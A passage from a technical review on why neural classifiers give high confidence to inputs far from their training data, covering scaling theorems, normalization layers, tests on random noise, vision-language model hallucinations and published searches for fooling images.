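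Unfamiliar images may show the opposite trend. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift toward a fixed constant as inputs move further from the training distribution. This is compatible with the theorem, because an image can be very unlike the training images without having larger pixel values.

Other inputs have no such ceiling. Dates keep increasing, and a laboratory measurement or a sum of money can far exceed anything in the training data. Often only one of these values grows while the rest stay in their usual range. The proof is easy to adapt to this case, because the lemma holds for any straight path to infinity, not only for rays from the origin. If the input moves in direction d, the gap between classes k and j eventually grows at the rate (v_k − v_j) · d.

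When only one feature grows, this rate depends on a single column of V. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that confidence then tends to 1 if V has no zero entries and the feature's column has no duplicate entries. To see how often zeros occur, they examined a small classifier for two-dimensional points arranged in two interlocking crescents. About 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero somewhere in V, all of them in one unbounded region. This suggests zeros are uncommon, but the test covered only one small network with two inputs.

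*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) applies the same idea to time. Its classifiers predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and the scan's date. The paper states a corollary to Theorem 3.1 in which some inputs grow and others stay fixed, and proves it by absorbing the fixed inputs into the first layer's biases.

As stated, the corollary's condition on V is too weak. Suppose the two logits are t and t + m, where t is the date and m is a measurement from the scan. A ReLU network can compute both exactly, since t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). The rows of V are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which differ, so the condition of Theorem 3.1 holds. But the gap between the logits is m at every date, so the network never becomes more confident as t increases. Ulmer and Cinà's condition excludes this case because the column for t contains the same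 number twice. Exact duplicates are probably rare in trained networks, but if two entries are nearly equal, confidence could take centuries to approach its limit.

Hoffmann and Klein also tested their classifiers over realistic periods, training on scans from 2005–2008 and testing on later scans of returning patients. They report the calibration error, the average difference between confidence and the share of correct predictions. For an ordinary ReLU network, it was 0.10 within the training period, 0.52 for 2016–2022 and 0.55 for 2023–2025.

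These figures fit the theorem, but they don't isolate its effect. The last period has only 11 scans. The network's predictions also got much worse, and its F1 score, averaged over the three disease stages, fell from 49% to about 6%. Calibration error rises when accuracy collapses, even if confidence doesn't change.

Their simulation has the same problem. Its network, which also takes a patient's earlier scans and scores into account, fell from 78% accuracy to 14% outside the training period, with a calibration error of 0.64. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy throughout, its average confidence was about 78%, roughly equal to its accuracy within the training period. The network may have failed to become less confident without coming close to the certainty that the theorem predicts in the limit.

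### Other activation functions

The proof relies on flat-sided regions, which smooth activation functions don't produce. The most important smooth activation function is GELU, which is common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, so its output is close to the input when the input is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

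If scaling up the input drives a single ReLU network's confidence to 1, it does the same in a GELU network with the same weights, because GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. Replacing every ReLU with a GELU changes each output of the first layer by at most 0.17. The next layer multiplies these differences by fixed weights, and its own GELUs add at most another 0.17. After the last layer, the two networks' logits differ by at most some constant C, however large the input is. The gap between any two logits is therefore at most 2C smaller in the GELU network, so the gaps that grow without limit in the ReLU network also grow without limit in the GELU network.

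*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows this growth in trained networks, though in ones that predict a number instead of a class. The networks used GELU units and were trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A single GELU flattens on one side, but a trained network usually has units facing both ways, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks kept growing in both directions. In the exception, every unit faced the same way. One network with 64 hidden units gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. These outputs are far below the correct answer of 40,000, but they lie close to a straight line, and linear growth is enough to saturate softmax.

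Sigmoid units behave differently because their outputs stay between 0 and 1. In the same experiment, a sigmoid network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A classifier with a final hidden layer of sigmoids has bounded logits, so its confidence cannot tend to 1, though it can level off very close to 1 if the output weights are large.

### Normalization layers

Many networks rescale their activations between layers, and whether this affects the theorem depends on where the scale comes from. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from the current batch during training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, replace them with fixed values once training ends, so the layer then only multiplies each activation by one constant and adds another. The network therefore remains affine on each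 region, and Theorem 3.1 applies unchanged.

Layer normalization (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, *Layer Normalization*, 2016) computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each input, across all the activations in a layer. If an input makes every activation ten times larger, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, and the factor cancels. Ba and colleagues show that scaling a single input therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, which is not true of batch normalization. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that the factor also cancels in RMSNorm, a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

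Adding layer normalization just before the output layer of the small two-class network stops scaling from changing its confidence. The input (1, 0.5) gives hidden activations of 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so normalization turns them into 1 and −1. The logit gap is then 2 and the confidence is 0.88, whether the input is multiplied by 1, 10 or 20. Normalization also raises the confidence at the original size from 0.62 to 0.88.

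The cancellation is exact only if no biases come before the normalization. With earlier biases, the activations along a ray eventually take the form αu + c, with u and c fixed. As α grows, c becomes negligible compared with αu, and the normalized activations usually approach fixed values, so the logits and the confidence do too.

Layer normalization removes the guarantee that confidence tends to 1, but that final confidence can still be very high. Without learned rescaling, layer normalization gives a vector of 512 activations a length of at most √512, or about 22.6. If the weight vectors of two classes are a distance of 1 apart, the gap between their logits can reach about 22.6, not counting the output biases, which is well into softmax saturation.

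Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the average output of the trained networks grow without limit. With a single normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded for every training set. They also found that, in small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, outputs beyond the training data continued in a straight line without normalization but leveled off with it.

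Their guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, even with layer normalization, no single bound covers every set of weights that fits the training data equally well. The logit gaps can also keep growing if a skip connection carries unnormalized activations around the normalization layer straight to the output, because those activations grow with the input.

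## How confident are classifiers on random noise?

Researchers have to measure a classifier's confidence on an ordinary image of static, because the scaling theorem cannot predict it. Their results vary widely. Some networks average over 90% confidence on noise, while some large modern ones are rarely as confident on noise as on a photograph.

### Early tests with Gaussian noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested several MNIST classifiers on 10,000 images in which every pixel came from a standard normal distribution, and a CIFAR-10 classifier on 1,000 such images. They counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error.

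| Classifier | Error rate | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, maxout network with ten sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, RBF network | 0% | none |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The last column covers only the errors. The first network gave the remaining 1.65% of images a confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, so its MMC over all the noise was between 0.91 and 0.92.

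Softmax regression makes confident mistakes on noise even though it is a linear classifier, so these mistakes don't require depth. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models built from linear parts, deep or shallow, are "overwhelmingly likely" to mishandle a random input. This conclusion fits the maxout networks better than softmax regression, which handled 40% of the noise correctly by the researchers' own standard.

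Replacing softmax with sigmoids reduced the error rate by about 30 percentage points. A sigmoid scores each class separately, so all ten scores can be low at once. For example, if the logit for class 5 is −1 and the other nine are −8, softmax gives class 5 a probability of 0.99 because it depends only on the gap of 7, while the sigmoid gives it 0.27. But the network with sigmoids still made an error on 68% of the images, meaning at least one logit was above zero for each of them. Changing the output layer also changes the training objective, so the softmax formula may not account for the whole difference.

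The RBF network made no errors because the noise was far from every digit. The Euclidean distance between two random MNIST digits is about 10, while an image of standard normal noise is about 29.5 from a typical digit. If an RBF unit's response falls to 0.1 at a distance of 10, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 29.5.

The test also doesn't separate the effect of the noise's randomness from the effect of its size. The squares of the 784 pixel values average 1, so a standard normal image has a length of about √784 = 28, while a typical digit has a length of about 9. In a maxout or ReLU network without biases, shrinking the noise to a digit's length would divide every logit gap by about three. If the other nine classes had equal logits, a confidence of 0.928 would drop to about 0.35. Real networks have biases, so this is only a rough estimate, but much of the 92.8% could come from the noise's size rather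 than its randomness.

The CIFAR-10 test has a milder version of this problem. The preprocessed photographs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 was about twice as strong.

Hendrycks and Gimpel got a similar result with a different kind of network. Their MNIST classifier, which had three layers of 256 GELU units, averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise. Their convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both averaged 77%, while a uniform prediction would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident on noise than on photographs of unfamiliar scenes, where it averaged 56%.

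The AUROC for Gaussian noise was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 but 0.88 on CIFAR-100, even though average confidence on the noise was the same in both tests.

### Smoothed noise with valid pixel values

The blurred noise that Hein and colleagues used has only valid pixel values, so it is not oversized. Their blur, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 pixels, turned the fine grain into soft blotches. They trained all their networks with weight decay, because it is known to reduce overconfidence by itself. Their ordinary networks were still confident about the noise:

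| Training data | MMC on test images | MMC on noise | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.943 | 0.325 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.928 |

The first column explains much of the difference in detection. On MNIST, the average confidence on digits is 0.991. If 5% of the digits had a confidence below 0.82, they alone would pull the average below that. So a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits must be about 0.82 or higher, and noise, with an average confidence of 0.463, seldom reaches it.

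The same calculation puts the SVHN threshold at 0.60 or higher, and about a third of the noise passes it. On CIFAR-10, the average shortfall is 0.051, too large for the calculation to set a minimum. The classifier mislabels about 9% of the test photographs and assigns low confidence to many others, so the threshold must be low to accept 95% of the photographs. Its confidence on noise is also higher than the MNIST classifier's, and most of the noise passes.

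CIFAR-100 noise is the hardest of the four to detect, even though average confidence on it is lower than on CIFAR-10 noise. The CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels 32% of its test photographs, and its average confidence on them is only 0.751.

The lower confidence can still reflect a larger logit gap. If all the other classes have equal logits, a confidence of 0.825 with 10 classes requires a gap of about 3.7, while a confidence of 0.614 with 100 classes requires a gap of about 5.1.

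Some classifiers were more confident about noise than about unfamiliar pictures, and others were not. The MNIST classifier was less confident about noise than about any set of unfamiliar pictures in the test, which included clothing, letters and gray photographs. The SVHN classifier's average confidence was between 0.72 and 0.73 for both noise and photographs. Both CIFAR classifiers were more confident about noise than about any set of unfamiliar pictures.

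### Why most noise gets the same few labels

The confident answers in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests were concentrated in a few classes. The maxout network labeled 45.3% of its MNIST errors as 5s and none as 8s. The CIFAR-10 network labeled 49.7% of its errors as frogs and the rest as birds, cats, deer or dogs. The network in the 3Blue1Brown lesson also labeled its one noise image a 5, but a single image is very weak evidence.

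Goodfellow and colleagues report the skew without explaining it, but it may arise because some classes have larger total weights than others. A linear classifier's logit for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias. If the pixels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, so the weighted sum averages half the total of the class's weights. That average is part of the class's logit for every noise image, and only the deviation from it varies between images. A class whose weights have a large total therefore has an advantage on every noise image.

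Standard normal pixels average zero, which removes this advantage in a linear classifier, but hidden layers restore it. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average output is positive even when its input averages zero. If that input is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average output is about 0.4s. Maxout units have a similar effect because they output the largest of several values. The next layer then receives roughly the same pattern of averages from every noise image.

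The effect is stronger in convolutional networks that average their features over the image. Averaging 64 independent positions makes the random variation eight times smaller and leaves the mean unchanged. Two images of static share almost no pixel values, but their features can be nearly identical after this averaging.

This also limits what a large noise sample can establish. If the images produce nearly the same input to the last layer, testing 10,000 of them measures one network's response very precisely but provides little information about other networks. A second training run might produce a network that predicts another class, or the same class with a smaller gap.

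### Different recipes for noise

Papers use different settings for "Gaussian noise." Goodfellow and colleagues used a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) used a mean of 0.5 and chose a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5 for each image. At 0.05, the image is gray with faint grain. They also tested coin-flip noise, which sets each color value to 0 or 1, and photographs with their pixels shuffled.

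The recipes differ in strength as well as appearance. The table applies them to a 28-by-28 grayscale image, before any clipping to the valid range:

| Noise | Values outside 0 to 1 | Length of the image vector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, variance 1 | 62% | 31.3 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 66% | 28.0 |
| Coin flips between 0 and 1 | 0% | 19.8 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0% | 16.2 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.05 | 0% | 14.1 |
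| Typical digit with its pixels shuffled | 0% | 9.4 |

Shuffling leaves the length unchanged, so a confident answer on a shuffled digit can't be due to scaling.

The type of noise matters even when the network stays the same. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier, the AUROC was 0.90 on Gaussian noise but 0.99 on uniform noise.

Preprocessing can also change the strength of the noise, so two tests both described as using standard normal noise can differ more than threefold in scale. Many classifiers standardize their inputs by subtracting the average pixel value of the training set and dividing by its standard deviation, which are about 0.13 and 0.31 for MNIST. If a researcher draws the noise as raw pixels and then standardizes it, its length is about 92. If the noise is fed in after that step, its length is only 28, the same as a typical standardized digit's.

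Shrinking an image usually weakens fine-grained noise because it averages neighboring pixels, and the average of four independent pixel values has half the standard deviation of a single one. Blurred noise weakens much less because its neighboring pixels are already similar. Large photographs are often shrunk before classification, so the network may receive weaker noise than the researcher generated.

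### ImageNet classifiers and vision transformers

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They built 17 sets of 400 synthetic images, with the same sizes and file formats as real ImageNet pictures. Besides noise, the sets include plain colors and stripes, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered its lens. A method fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold where it accepts 95% of real ImageNet pictures.

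The results show how often classifiers accepted noise, not their average confidence, and the confidence thresholds for acceptance on ImageNet are low. The threshold was 0.38 for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. A classifier could therefore pass every test while giving noise a confidence of 0.3, which is 300 times what each class would get if confidence were split evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

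A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The base-size version of ViT, the best-known design, was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Using softmax confidence alone, it failed none of the 17 tests, and its highest acceptance rate was 4.2%. It accepted none of the coin-flip noise and 0.5% of the heavily blurred noise.

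Other classifiers did worse. The first three in this table also had pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and the ViT did not:

| Classifier | Gaussian noise accepted | Shuffled photographs accepted | Shuffled and blurred photographs accepted | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.2% | 14.2% | 52.2% | 4 |
| BiT-m | 48.2% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 11 |
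| ViT-B, no pretraining | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5.5% | 7 |

Blurring had no consistent effect. It made shuffled photographs much harder for EfficientNetV2-M to reject, but much easier for the ViT without pretraining. Rejecting Gaussian noise also did not guarantee rejecting the other inputs. The ViT without pretraining rejected all the Gaussian noise but accepted nearly half of the shuffled photographs.

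BiT-m, which had the worst results, is the only network in the table that uses ReLU. The others use GELU or another smooth function. This doesn't show that ReLU is the cause, because BiT-m is also the oldest of the three convolutional designs, and DeiT3 did badly with GELU. DeiT3 is a transformer with nearly the same architecture and size as ViT, similar pretraining and slightly higher accuracy, but it failed eight tests and accepted 72.8% of the images in its worst one. The two differ mainly in their training recipe, so neither the transformer architecture nor the activation function can explain ViT's success.

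Pretraining seems to help. With it, the ViT went from seven failed tests to none, and ConvNeXt-B accepted 13.5% of horizontal stripe images, down from 60.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most detection methods failed fewer tests on pretrained networks, though many combinations of method and network still failed badly.

More elaborate scores were sometimes much worse than softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. With a ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, it accepted every coin-flip image, while softmax confidence accepted none. This score and two related ones each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers.

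*Mahalanobis++* (2025) repeated the noise tests, changing the score only by normalizing the feature vectors before measuring distances. This removed most of the failures, which suggests that the feature norm had caused them. The score is separate from the logits and softmax confidence, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers themselves became less confident about noise.

### Vision-language models

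CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and applying softmax to the similarities. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two versions this way, and the larger one failed none of the 17 tests, while the smaller one failed one, with a worst acceptance rate of 17%.

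Models that answer in sentences are harder to test. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A language model takes these vectors and the question, then chooses each word of the answer by softmax over its vocabulary. The logits for each word therefore depend on the picture, the question and the answer so far.

Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, gave Gaussian noise to two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-OWL2. They asked about objects that could not be there and counted how often the model's answer denied the object:

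| Type of question | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-OWL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the object? | 69% | 72% |
| What surrounds the object? | 15% | 16% |
| What if we removed the object? | 10% | 12% |

The picture was noise every time, and only the question changed. If the noise had produced a strong signal for a car, the first type of question should have revealed it too. The steep drop suggests that the wording was responsible. A question about what surrounds the car assumes there is a car, and in ordinary text people usually answer such a question by describing the surroundings. The language model may give such an answer a high probability before the picture has any influence.

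The 10% and 12% figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a model can answer "What if we removed the car?" hypothetically, saying that the street would look emptier, without claiming to see a car. The test also recorded only whether the answer contained a denial, not the probability the model assigned to it, so these percentages aren't comparable with an MMC. Both models are also several generations old.

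Seth and colleagues found a further sign of language habits in LLaVA-1.5's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. On the benchmark's ordinary pictures, the attention to image vectors was close to zero. However, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged the attention over all the image patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 patches, so even if the picture received half of all the attention, each patch would average less than 0.001.

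More recent studies have mostly used damaged, altered or blank pictures instead of pure static. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, was asked what was on a sheep. It correctly answered that there was a tag on the ear and stated 95% confidence. After the researchers added a small amount of noise to the photograph, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. This stated confidence is generated text, not a softmax probability for a class, and a model can write "95%" by default whatever its logits are.

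In *NoLan* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 answered that there were seven dwarfs when shown a picture of Snow White with six, and it gave the same answer with no picture. In the paper's tests, the image encoder could often detect which objects were present even when the full model got them wrong, so the encoder was not the weak point. *NoLan* concludes that language habits influence hallucinated answers more than correct ones.

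*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) found evidence that not every such error comes from language. It asked models about attributes the pictured objects lacked, such as a wrong color or material. Each question went through the model twice, once with the real picture and once with a blank gray image, which shows what the model would answer from the words alone. Across 10,791 questions whose correct answer was no, the logits from the real picture predicted false yes answers better than those from the gray image. The gray-image logits helped predict errors about color but not about material.

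These were real pictures, whose shapes and colors can mislead a model. Static may affect it far less, and results from a blank gray image may not apply to static. Running each question with static, with a gray image and with no image would separate the two explanations. If the same answer leads by the same margin in all three cases, the model's confidence comes from the words. If the margin grows only with static, the noise itself is producing a large logit gap, as it does in an ordinary classifier.

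## What did the search for fooling images show?

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that two ReLU networks would classify with extreme confidence, rather than sampling random noise. They used ready-made versions of both networks. LeNet, a small convolutional network, mislabeled 0.94% of MNIST test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, mislabeled 42.6% of its test photographs. The researchers had originally hoped the search would produce recognizable pictures of each class, not fool the networks.

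### How the search worked

They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. For every class, it stores a champion, the image that has so far received the highest probability for that class. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stored image at random.
2. Alter it at random.
3. Run the altered image through the network to get a probability for every class.
4. Wherever the altered image beats a champion, store it as the new champion for that class.

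An image that fails as a lizard can become the best starfish image found so far. The algorithm needs the network's output probabilities, but not its weights.

How the images look depends on how the algorithm stores them. With direct encoding, it stores each pixel separately, as one brightness value for MNIST and three color values for ImageNet. The values start as uniform random noise. Each initially has a 10% chance of changing whenever the algorithm alters an image, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because neighboring pixels change independently, the results are optimized noise that still looks like static.

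The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color. One CPPN generates the whole picture, so changing one weight can alter many pixels. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians, which produce regular patterns. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a Gaussian makes the picture symmetrical from left to right.

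Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used CPPNs to evolve recognizable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name a visitor had given it. The CPPN encoding alone therefore could not explain any unrecognizable images the search produced.

### Easy on digits, harder on photographs

The table gives the median confidence of the champions:

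| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, every run found static that LeNet labeled with at least 99.99% confidence, for every digit, in fewer than 50 generations.

Finding static that fooled the ImageNet network was much harder. After 20,000 generations, the search had found an image with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Static that AlexNet confidently labels as a robin was therefore an exception that took a long search to find. The median confidence of 21.59% is still about 216 times an even share of 0.1%. If the other 999 classes have equal logits, a confidence of 21.59% requires the top logit to exceed them by about 5.6, while 99% requires about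 11.5.

CPPN images did far better with a quarter of the generations. AlexNet's median confidence on them was close to its median of 86.7% on the real photographs it labeled correctly, so any confidence threshold that rejected most of them would also have rejected about half of those photographs.

Many of these images contain features of the class the network assigns them. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange on watery blue. On MNIST, images labeled 1 tend to have vertical bars. Patterns often repeat across the picture, and erasing some of the copies slightly lowered the confidence in many images. The network seems to add up evidence from local details regardless of whether their arrangement makes sense.

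Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The network may have learned these animals better because ImageNet has many photographs of them. Or softmax may limit the confidence in any one breed, because a pattern that raises the logit for one breed of spaniel probably raises the logits for similar breeds too.

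The low median for static also reflects the search method. If the chance of altering each value kept halving as described, then after 15,000 generations each round of changes would have altered, on average, fewer than one of the image's 196,608 values. The search may have nearly stalled long before it ended.

Gradient ascent, which uses the network's weights, was more successful. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class, then adjusts all the pixel values to raise that probability. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus very faint noise and reached 99.99% confidence for 20 example classes. The images were mostly unrecognizable. Penalizing large pixel values made them more recognizable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

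### Longer searches and newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the evolutionary search on AlexNet and got similar results, with medians of 25.89% for static and 90.81% for CPPN images. They then searched for static on two newer networks and with a larger budget:

| Network | Median after about 8,000 images per class | Median after about 50,000 images per class |
|---|---|---|
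| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 95.08% | 99.49% |

Static images that were classified confidently were therefore rare only for some networks, and only when the search was limited to its original number of attempts. With about six times as many attempts, the search found such images for nearly every AlexNet class.

The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with static, although a ViT of the same size, also trained without extra data, accepted none of the Gaussian noise in the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues. The two studies may have used differently trained copies, but the contrast suggests that a model's ability to reject random static is a poor guide to how well it resists a search for fooling images.

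Gupta and colleagues also tried a simpler search. It started from a black image, changed one color value of one pixel at a time, and kept each change that made the target class more probable. After 50,000 attempts per class, the vision transformer's median confidence was 99.61%, although only 3.6% of the pixels had changed. Starting from random pixels worked less well.

### One step from random noise

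Goodfellow and colleagues responded to the original experiment by calling the use of evolution to find fooling images "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. They instead start with Gaussian noise and take a single gradient step, moving every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the chosen class more probable. If the network doesn't give that class at least 50% probability, they draw new noise and try again.

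On the CIFAR-10 network, one step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. Airplanes were the hardest class. One step succeeded 24.7% of the time for them, or about once in four attempts.

The result for trucks is the most informative because the network had labeled none of the unaltered noise as a truck with more than 50% confidence, whereas frog was already its most common wrong answer. So if a class doesn't appear among the answers on random noise, that doesn't show that noise-like images of that class are hard to find. Random pixels may just rarely line up with the right weights, while a gradient step adjusts all 3,072 values at once to line up with them.

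This test was easier than the evolutionary one because it required 50% confidence instead of 99%, used noise about twice as strong as the photographs, and had only ten classes. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the method may work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class may also raise another class's score.

Repeated gradient steps can overcome that difficulty. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) started from random pixels and took gradient steps until an ImageNet-trained AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the target class more than 99% confidence. The resulting images still looked like static. This supports another claim by Goodfellow and colleagues, that the elaborate patterns in CPPN images come from the search method and aren't needed to fool a network.

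### Transfer between networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether CPPN images evolved to fool one network would also fool another that differed only in its random starting weights, which would not be expected if each network had its own random flaws. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the images, but both networks had at least 99% confidence in that label for only 6.1% of the images. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

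Fooling images transferred less often between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match about 0.1% of the time. The search therefore finds some patterns that several networks associate with a class, but the near-certainty usually depends on the particular network.

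Averaging the outputs of several networks made the search harder but didn't stop it. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search against the average output of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 classes had an image with at least 90%. An average of 90% means that each network gave the class at least 70%, since the other two can contribute at most 100% each.

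### Retraining with a "fooling" class

Another possible defense is to collect the fooling images and retrain the network with them as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues did this on MNIST, starting with 6,000 CPPN images in an eleventh class. They evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of them to the class and repeated this until they had trained 15 networks. Median confidence fell as low as 72.5% for one network, but it was 99.15% for the last, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

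The same idea worked much better on ImageNet. After the network was trained with 9,000 fooling images in a new class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, its median confidence on newly evolved CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It was no worse at labeling ordinary photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, and it assigned 45 of them to the fooling class. So it had learned to spot CPPN images, including ones that people could recognize. This makes the fall to 11.7% weaker evidence of a general defense, because other kinds of fooling images might not look like CPPN images.

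Gupta and colleagues retrained their networks on both kinds of image, with mostly disappointing results:

| Network | Static: before | Static: after | CPPN: before | CPPN: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 99.72% | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 2.60% | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 99.95% | 79.48% | 75.42% |

They adjusted only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network. That may explain why AlexNet improved so much less this time, because a new last layer can't separate images with nearly the same features. ResNet-50's features evidently did distinguish evolved static from photographs. Even so, the search that starts from a black image reached a median of 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50 when given three times as many attempts.

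### Discriminative and generative models

Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images by noting that a discriminative model learns only p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an image x. Training draws boundaries between the classes, and these boundaries divide the whole input space, including areas without training images. The region assigned to a class can therefore be far larger than the area its real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without being near any of the class's real examples.

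A generative model of the full joint distribution also provides p(x), the probability of the image, so one could discount the label when p(x) is very low.

For example, suppose a single measurement x comes from one of two equally common classes, which follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 around −1 and 1. The exact probability of the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 10, this is 0.999999998, even though values near 10 are over 10¹⁷ times rarer than values near 1. The probability is correct if x came from one of the two classes, and only the low value of p(x) gives a reason to doubt that it did.

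Nguyen and colleagues could not test the idea on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not scale to such large images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model on MNIST. It mislabeled only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of digits altered to fool it, so a generative model is not automatically safe. They measured only its labels, not its p(x), so a low p(x) might still have exposed the altered digits.

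### Are the images really unrecognizable?

Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", though they allowed that people can sometimes see a resemblance once they know the label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by showing people 48 of the CPPN images and asking them to guess the machine's label. Given that label and one random alternative, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

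People also did better than chance when they had to choose among all 48 labels, and when the question was simply "What is this?" In another experiment, with eight images of static, 81% of participants matched labels to images more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone note that a close look at the static reveals a small "object", often near the center.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that these results exaggerate the agreement. In the 48-label test, 88% of people counted as agreeing with the machine, but that figure includes everyone who matched at least two of the 48 labels and half of those who matched exactly one. By this measure, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average person matched about 10% of the labels, compared with about 2% for guessing. For the static images, the average was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

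The choice of alternatives also mattered. AlexNet labels one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. With random alternatives, "volcano" may be the only label that fits the color. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all contain such a curve. For ten images tested this way, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

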